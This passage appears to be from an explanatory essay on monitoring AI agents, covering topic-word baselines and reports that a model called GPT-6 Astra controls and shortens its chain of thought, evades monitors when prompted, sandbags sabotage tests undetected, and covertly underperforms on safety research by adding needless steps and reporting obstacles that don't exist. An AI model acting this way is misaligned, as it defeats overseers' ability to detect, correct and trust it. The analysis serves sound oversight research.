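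A harmless and probably beneficial change can make a topic baseline out of date. Suppose "honest" was active in 2% of an agent's ordinary runs before the training and 60% afterwards. With the old counts, "honest" would score 5.6 bits of surprise in most new runs, when it should score 0.7. Re-measuring the baseline after the training would fix this.

Training can also make familiar topics harder to detect. If an overseer counts a topic only when it is among the top 25 words, each word training adds to that list pushes another out. "Credential" could fall from 20th place to 30th without becoming less active. Scoring the word against unrelated words, as in the measure of evaluation awareness, largely avoids this problem.

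If training makes "honest" appear in nearly every run, its absence might become a warning sign. A baseline can score absences too. If the topic was active in 95% of reference runs, a run without it would score 4.3 bits, about as much as a run with "credential" in the earlier invented example. Nobody knows whether words about honesty disappear when a model trained this way deceives, but researchers could test this on the same two benchmarks.

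It is harder to tell what a change in the readout means for behaviour. In the model that had learned to cheat at coding, safety training reduced the number of deception words, but the model still misbehaved on agentic coding tasks. An overseer who looked only at the word count would have been too optimistic. After any training that changes how often stance words appear, the overseer needs new evidence of how the agent behaves.

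### GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought

Side effects are already a practical problem for monitors that read written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability much at the scale the company was then using. In March 2026, the company's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still described this difficulty as good news for safety. By September, OpenAI's newest model no longer struggled to control its chain of thought.

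OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In OpenAI's tests, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, researchers asked Astra to modify its reasoning in a particular way, and it complied 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

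Telling Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning sometimes made it write much less. Even at the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. A monitor that only counted off-task topics in the written reasoning would have found nothing in those runs, but one that also watched the tool calls would have had the attack itself to examine.

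OpenAI's strongest evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told or encouraged Astra to evade monitoring. There, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. The company infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which fits the argument that a model has to write down its thoughts when a task is hard enough.

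However, monitorability had already fallen before anyone told Astra to evade monitoring, and the instruction reduced it further. OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on a model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

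*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about why this is happening. It studies two rough proxies for monitorability, which are how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase control. The OpenAI researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Developers make all these changes for other reasons, so keeping graders away from the reasoning wouldn't prevent the decline.

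One such change is the looped transformer, which runs its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. This lets a model compute more without writing anything. OpenAI used the design in Astra, and Fortune (2026) reports that this alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. A tool such as the J-lens might need a separate matrix for each pass through a looped layer.

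OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Even so, Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI is also investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning.

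An internal readout might help in cases like one from OpenAI's research, described in the company's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Staff noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In a follow-up test with matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work.

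OpenAI has not established a motive. Marcus Williams, who commented on the results, suggests that the model may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. The chain of thought sometimes contained a brief ethical doubt, but usually not the decision that followed. If Williams is right, words such as "suspicious" or "refuse" might have been active inside the model while it wrote about invented obstacles. Comparing the two descriptions of the same task would be a good way to look for them.
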